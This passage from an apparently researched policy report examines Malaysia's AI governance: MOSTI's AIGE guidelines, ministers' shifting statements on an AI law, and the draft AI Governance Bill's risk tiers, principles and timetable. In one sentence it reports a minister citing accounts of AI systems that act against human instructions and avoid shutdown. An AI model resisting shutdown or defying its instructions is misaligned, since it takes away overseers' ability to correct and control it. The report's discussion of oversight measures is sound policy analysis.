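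In May 2025, Chang had partly answered the complaint about enforcement by saying that existing laws, such as the Communications and Multimedia Act and the Penal Code, could still apply. Those laws may help against scammers, whose misuse of AI was a growing concern at the time, but applying them does not meet the demand for audits and risk assessments before harm occurs.

### Think tanks and academics

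The think tanks were less eager for a law. In *Future of Malaysia's AI governance*, a white paper for the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, Said and Nabilah (2024) advised against rushing into hard regulation, because a poorly prepared law could hold back innovation or damage trust between users, industry and government. They recommended strengthening existing laws on crime and discrimination first. ISIS is not listed among the AIGE's contributors, but Microsoft is, and one of Microsoft's Malaysian employees commented on the white paper.

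Said and Nabilah base their case partly on how Malaysia came to regulate cybersecurity. Under a 2008 policy, operators of critical infrastructure initially had few strict duties and took part in exercises to build trust. The Cabinet imposed obligations in 2010, such as compliance with an international security standard. The National Security Council defined the agencies' roles more fully in 2013, and a Cyber Security Act followed in 2024. Data protection offers another model, in which industries turned the general principles of the 2010 data protection Act into codes of practice.

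These precedents support starting with soft rules, but they had backing that the AIGE lacks. The cybersecurity policy had agencies responsible for each sector, and the data protection codes interpreted an existing statute. The white paper describes Malaysia's AI bodies as "unconnected players", and its chart of AI governance places MOSTI's seven principles under the roadmap, not under the AIGE, which was then two months old.

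Participants at a Khazanah Research Institute roundtable on 27 August 2024, shortly before the launch, showed a similar preference for soft rules. Jun-E Tan's *Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* (2024) reports that 25 of the 31 who voted preferred standards to laws. On a second question, 23 of 30 preferred rules for each sector to a general law like the EU's. The think tank had gathered the participants to discuss AI policy, so their votes cannot represent the views of Malaysian industry or the public.

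Tan also wrote that the debate had "moved beyond ethical principles" to regulatory frameworks and practical action. Her article, published a month after MOSTI launched ethical principles she had contributed to, does not mention them. Like the other critics, she objected to siloed and overlapping government initiatives, and she hoped the new National AI Office would coordinate them.

The institute's full report, *AI Governance in Malaysia* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable. It counted the release of national guidelines as notable progress, but listed limited state capacity and poor coordination among the remaining challenges. The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI's impact crucial for governance framework* (2025) interpreted the findings as showing an urgent need for regulatory action. In Malay Mail on the same day, however, Tan and her co-author Nik Syafiah Anis Nik Sharifulden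 recommended a softer approach for now, possibly followed by tighter laws. The Khazanah Research Institute's article *What AI risks concern Malaysia* listed "clear and cohesive" guidelines first among its proposals for making the country readier for AI, which suggests that the institute did not think the AIGE had already provided them.

University researchers have mostly cited the AIGE without examining it. *Malaysia's AI-Driven Education Landscape* (2025) calls it a comprehensive framework for transparency, accountability and inclusivity in education, which overstates its scope because MOSTI did not write it for schools. Mohd Sharef summarises the guidelines, including their conditions for effective governance (such as funding, trained professionals and a centre for AI ethics), but does not ask whether Malaysia meets them.

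### Signs of use

The National AI Office's *Practical Guide* is the clearest example of a body building on the AIGE. It applies MOSTI's seven principles to a six-stage life cycle, from planning a system to monitoring it, and is meant for both public and private organisations. Under the fairness principle, for example, an organisation should collect representative data and build a model whose algorithm does not perpetuate bias. The guide warns that organisations often neglect validation, and suggests that hospitals may need an extra stage for clinical checks. It is also far shorter than the AIGE. MOSTI had said that the guidelines needed to be simple enough for stakeholders to understand, which is hard to achieve in more than 130 pages. But the guide is also voluntary, and its existence does not show that companies use it.

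MOSTI also wanted sectors such as healthcare and finance to write their own guidelines based on the AIGE. Said and Nabilah cite the Securities Commission's principles on AI for capital markets, and Mohd Sharef mentions advice on generative AI from the Ministry of Higher Education, the Malaysian Qualifications Agency and several universities. Neither source links this guidance to the AIGE, so it is not evidence of uptake. Responding to Fadillah's proposal to teach the ethics of technology in schools, Chang told The Star at the launch that MOSTI would keep working with the digital, education and higher education ministries to keep the guidelines relevant. In 2026, the National University of Singapore's *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance* still reported a need to turn abstract principles into sector-specific guidelines.

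*Intelligent Automation for FDI Facilitation* (2025) proposes an AI system to help officials process tariff exemptions. The paper says that its approach aligns with the AIGE, and mentions data privacy, explainable decisions and oversight by officers, but it does not test the design against the seven principles one by one. At most, it shows that researchers designing software for the government knew of the guidelines and thought them worth citing.

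The number of organisations that follow the AIGE is unknown. Chang gave no figure when he said that industry had agreed to it, and Naidu and kristin give none in arguing the opposite. PIKOM proposes to track the percentage of companies that adhere to AI ethics guidelines, along with public trust and reductions in bias, but its framework contains no results and no method for checking whether a company complies.

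There is no sign of a revised edition. Deloitte called the 2024 text the "first installment" and expected the next to cover generative AI. In July 2026, Rahmat Lim & Partners still described the September 2024 guidelines and mentioned no later edition.

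## Chang Lih Kang on binding law, and the move to a bill, 2024 to 2026

Chang Lih Kang was talking about an AI law more than a year before his ministry, MOSTI, published the AIGE. In *An eye on AI*, an article from the MOSTI technology agency MRANTI that seems to date from 2023, he called AI regulations "the end goal" and said a code of ethics would come first. In July 2023, Malay Mail reported, citing his remarks to The Star, that MOSTI was preparing a bill that would require public labels on AI-generated material. Chang wanted the law to cover transparency, data privacy, accountability and cybersecurity, and thought it could also promote research and public education.

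By October 2023 he was less definite. After a question in the Dewan Rakyat, the lower house of Parliament, about monitoring AI, he wrote on Facebook that the code of ethics would form the basis of AI regulation. MOSTI was now "examining the need" for an AI Act, according to Bernama's *Mosti Developing Code Of Ethics, Governance For Ai* (2023), and he warned that relying on law alone would slow innovation. In a written reply probably from about the same time, quoted in Harapan Daily's *Government prefers soft approach in monitoring AI tech*, he said the government preferred standards and codes of ethics because AI was still new in Malaysia and a "hard approach" would impede start-ups.

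His next statements sounded stricter. The Vibes' *AI* (2023) reported on 1 November that the government planned a framework to hold people accountable for violating human rights through AI. On 4 December, in Tapah, Chang said that MOSTI would soon present the guidelines and regulations that all sectors needed to adhere to (Bernama's *Mosti To Present Full Framework For Ai Code Of Ethics* (2023)). When Chang announced the AIGE's launch date at a village programme in Segamat in August 2024, The Sun Daily similarly reported that it would provide "guidelines and regulations" that stakeholders "must adhere to".

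Four weeks later, at the launch, he called the AIGE a reference and not a legal requirement. He hoped some parts of it would eventually become law, but said this might take time. When reporters asked why the government had not already legislated, he said existing laws were adequate, according to The Star.

The "must" in the August report, which seems to contradict this, was the reporter's paraphrase. Chang also told companies at the launch to treat the guidelines as "a discipline to adhere to", so he probably meant an expectation all along. A company that read only the August report could still reasonably have prepared for binding rules.

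On 3 May 2025, after opening an entrepreneurship summit in Ipoh, Chang said there was no clear timeline for a law. The Vibes quoted him as calling a law "our ultimate goal" and saying the AIGE would serve as a reference and "eventually be enforced as law". This is his latest known statement on the subject. He was still science minister at the time, but it is unconfirmed whether he held the office in December 2026.

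Between July and October 2023, well before the launch, Chang retreated from preparing a bill, which implied he had decided a law was needed, to examining whether one was needed. His aim hardly changed between "the end goal" of 2023 and "our ultimate goal" of 2025, and the later differences are mostly in wording and timing. The July report may have overstated how far MOSTI had got, although it quotes Chang directly on what "this AI Act" should contain.

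### The case for waiting, and the AIGE's case against it

Chang gave three reasons for putting guidelines first: the industry was young, strict rules could deter start-ups, and existing laws already dealt with misuse. The last reason is weaker for a customer refused by a bank than for a scam victim, because the bank may not have broken any law.

MOSTI itself argues against much of this in section B2.3 of the AIGE. It says that regulation may promote innovation by setting clear rules, and that without it the market might favour the cheapest AI over the most ethical. It adds that a country that does not regulate while others do will struggle to compete internationally. MOSTI blames a steep rise in the misuse of AI on the lack of regulation, but cites no figures.

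In the same section, MOSTI says that existing laws protecting human dignity often fall short when applied to AI, and that data privacy and non-discrimination laws need adjusting. This is hard to reconcile with Chang's assurance, on the day his ministry launched the text, that existing laws were adequate. MOSTI treats them as a stopgap until the federal government writes an AI law or amends other statutes. It calls statute the cornerstone of AI governance and gives guidelines a complementary role.

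In the most insistent foreword, Fadillah Yusof writes that policymakers "must establish policies and pass laws and regulations" that make technology safe and centred on consumers. Chang does not call for a law in his preface. He hopes the guidelines will be a reference that builds trust, reduces ethical risk and increases AI adoption.

These positions are compatible, since someone can believe a law is necessary and still want to begin with guidelines. But Chang's reasons support a short wait better than an open-ended one. A voluntary period is most useful when the government learns from it which requests companies can meet and which they ignore. MOSTI has published no such findings. Meanwhile, as Naidu and kristin object, organisations can deploy AI without assessing its risks.

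### How the Ministry of Digital took over

At the launch of the AIGE, Chang announced that the government would set up an AI office in November 2024. The National AI Office belongs to Gobind Singh Deo's Ministry of Digital, not MOSTI. In July 2025 the ministry described the office as the central coordinating unit for AI and was collecting public views for a National AI Action Plan (Ministry of Digital, 2025). According to The Sun, Gobind later said that the office would set broad standards while sector regulators kept their expertise and role.

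On 24 November 2025, less than seven months after Chang had said there was no timeline, Gobind announced that the government was in the final phase of drafting an AI Governance Bill (The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025)). Chang may have been speaking only for MOSTI in May, or work on the bill may have begun soon afterwards. In either case, the science minister was no longer the best source on the government's plans for an AI law.

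Gobind's phrase "final phase" turned out to be premature. In March 2026 the government agency MyDIGITAL was inviting outside organisations to bid for work on the bill, with proposals due on 14 April. In its *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*, it asked for experience in international benchmarking and comparative legal analysis, work that drafters usually need near the beginning. In July the consultancy Access Partnership still described the bill as "pre-drafting" in *Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026). Gobind may have meant that the policy was nearly settled, or the ministry may have started again.

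The National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 July. According to Access Partnership, a closed-door consultation with industry took place in June. Three weeks is short for a law that would reach every sector, and companies that attended in June had a head start. Naidu and kristin had argued in a policy paper, to which Sinar Project (2025) contributed, that Malaysia's commitments under the UN convention on discrimination against women require equal representation in public consultations. Equal representation is harder to achieve in a short consultation because small organisations have less time to respond.

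### Whom and what the bill would regulate

The consultation paper divides the regulated parties into developers and deployers. A developer materially shapes what an AI system can do, by training the model, adapting it, integrating it into a larger system or modifying it later. A deployer decides whether, where and how the system operates. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), one organisation can be both, and its responsibility depends on how much control it has at each stage of the system's life.

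The AIGE calls both a bank and its customer end users, a problem the bill would resolve. The bank would be a deployer, the vendor of its credit-scoring system would be a developer, and the customer would have no duties. If the bank retrained the system on its own data, it would also become a developer.

The bill would apply to systems that are designed, developed, used or put on the market in Malaysia, and to any system used by a deployer established there, wherever the servers are. It would exempt personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security. How widely the government interprets "security" will affect whether the bill covers the Ministry of Home Affairs' crime prediction system, which Naidu and kristin criticised. Access Partnership reports that the paper mentions welfare decisions as a possible high-risk use, which suggests that the bill, unlike the Personal Data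 Protection Act, would cover at least some government bodies.

The paper sorts AI systems into three tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** someone develops or deploys the system with intent to cause harm. The bill would prohibit it.
- **High risk:** nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it. The developer and deployer would have to assess risks, keep documentation, provide human oversight and monitor the system.
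- **Low risk:** the system presents no foreseeable material harm. Lighter requirements would apply.

"Harm" means death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the Federal Constitution, or a breach of any written law. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe the list as non-exhaustive. The paper's factors for assessing a risk are how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed.

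These tiers differ considerably from the AIGE's risk table, which lists social scoring and the manipulation of vulnerable people as unacceptable whatever the developer intends. Under the bill, a social scoring system would not fall into the prohibited tier if the company that built it sincerely believed it would help people. But because harm includes breaking any written law, the prohibited tier could cover a system designed to evade a minor regulation. The middle tier is also loosely defined, since almost any useful system creates some risk of harm.

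Under the list of harms, a bank customer who is refused a loan has been neither injured nor deprived of liberty, so credit scoring might count as high-risk only if it could lead the bank to break a law. Access Partnership, a consultancy, lists the paper's high-risk uses as clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure. It does not list credit, although it expects financial companies to be affected.

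### Incidents, chatbots and a safety institute

Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including failures, misuse, unexpected effects and near misses. A report would describe the incident, the foreseeable harm, what the organisation did to contain it and, if known, the root cause. Members of the public could also complain. A new Central AI Authority would oversee investigations, issue findings and keep a record to help it identify recurring weaknesses.

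The authority would also maintain the risk framework, train public bodies and run or oversee sandboxes, in which companies can test AI under supervision before the full requirements apply. The sandboxes would partly address Chang's worry about start-ups. The authority could delegate powers to existing regulators, so Bank Negara might adapt the national rules for banks.

Gobind explained to the Dewan Rakyat on 24 June 2026 that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility must rest with the people and organisations that build, supply, operate or use it. He wanted the bill to cover a system throughout its life, because a safe system can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to another system or uses it on a different group of people. The government did not intend to control AI output directly, according to Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem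 AI* (2026).

In October the Ministry of Digital said that companies making chatbots or apps for children would have to design them to be safe, reassess their risks regularly and filter out harmful material (The Star, *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry*, 2026). The filter requirement would regulate a chatbot's output, though it would not tell developers exactly what the chatbot may say.

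In Parliament on 24 November, Gobind mentioned AI companions that could make children emotionally dependent. The government was working with the ministries responsible for health and for women and families on crisis protocols and mandatory response mechanisms for such risks (Xinhua, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). Emotional dependence is not one of the four harms in the July paper, so the drafters will have to widen the list or deal with children separately.

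Gobind also told Parliament that the government was developing a Malaysia AI Safety Institute, which would research and test AI risks and develop evaluation methods. It would belong to AI Malaysia, which may be the permanent form of the National AI Office. Xinhua describes the institute as separate from the legislation, so it could presumably open before the bill passes.

The ministry's concerns had meanwhile broadened. On 28 October, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, Gobind said the bill was appropriate because the American AI company Anthropic had reported systems that act against human instructions and avoid being shut down. The AIGE already recommends that developers provide human control and an emergency shut-off. The published summaries of the consultation paper mention human oversight but no specific duty to ensure that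 systems can be shut down.

### From seven principles to five

Developers and deployers would have to give "due regard" to five principles, applying them in proportion to a system's nature, context and potential impact.

| AIGE principle | Closest principle in the bill | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Data governance | Fairness appears as a result of good data, without its own heading |
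| Reliability, safety and control | Safety and security; human dignity | Precautions depend on how foreseeable and severe the harm is |
| Privacy and security | Data governance | Covers the quality and origin of data as well as its security |
| Inclusiveness | None | No counterpart reported |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Applies to systems with "material effects" |
| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility must be traceable to identifiable persons |
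| Human benefit and happiness | Human dignity | Keeps human review of important decisions, drops happiness |

The most significant change is the loss of a separate fairness principle. A lender can train a model on accurate, lawfully obtained data and still refuse one ethnic group far more often than another. The AIGE includes only a vague instruction to design against this, but a duty about data might not cover it at all. Dropping the reference to happiness matters much less because nobody could have enforced it.

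For high-risk systems, the bill would turn several of Part C's requests into obligations, including risk analysis, documentation, human oversight and monitoring. It would also make reporting problems to a regulator compulsory. The Central AI Authority, a regulator with powers of investigation, would replace the advisory body that MOSTI proposed. Newswav's *AI governance bill mandates risk management and accountability* reports that in February 2026 the deputy digital minister, Wilson Ugak Kumbong, also listed transparency requirements and audits among the bill's tools.

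Most of the consumer rights in Part A have no reported equivalent. Members of the public could complain to the authority, but neither law firm's summary includes an individual right to compensation, to the deletion of data or to deal with a human instead of AI. Access Partnership lists "accountability and redress" as a principle without saying what redress would involve. The summaries also don't include the compulsory label on AI-generated content, which was the main feature of the law Chang described in 2023. In November 2025 the communications regulator was still studying whether labels were needed.

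It is also unclear how strictly the authority would enforce the new obligations. "Due regard" requires an organisation to apply the principles proportionately, which leaves room for argument about whether it has done enough. The authority could make requirements mandatory or voluntary depending on the risk tier, so many details would be settled after the bill passes. The law firms' summaries mention investigations and directions to reduce risk, but no fines.

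### The timetable and the link to the AIGE

In March 2026 the ministry planned to take the bill to Cabinet by mid-year, according to KPMG (2026). Access Partnership then expected it to reach Parliament in November or December. On 10 September Gobind said the bill would be tabled by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, though he still thought it possible in the quarter then under way (The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026)). The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reported that by 5 October he expected to table it early in 2027, with stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight for high-risk systems.

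The ministry was still drafting the bill on 28 October, and on 24 November Gobind was describing what it would do. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that he had tabled it. The target remained the first quarter of 2027, but the earlier delays are a reason to treat it with caution. Parliament would then have to debate and pass the bill, and the government would have to set up the authority.

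There appears to be no official statement that the bill builds on the AIGE. Chang said in October 2023 that the code of ethics would be the basis of AI regulation, and in May 2025 that the guidelines would eventually become law, but his ministry is not drafting the bill. At the launch, Gobind said only that the AIGE could strengthen existing laws, such as the Cyber Security Act. In its own account of the background, the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners presents the bill as a move from voluntary guidelines to enforceable accountability.

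The overlap in principles is weak evidence of a link, because transparency, accountability and safety appear in almost every AI framework. The Ministry of Digital is also developing its own AI Code of Ethics (AICE) to support the bill, along with a national platform for AI standards that Gobind launched in March 2026. The AICE may borrow from the AIGE, but the ministry would have had less need to write another code if it had intended the AIGE to accompany its law.
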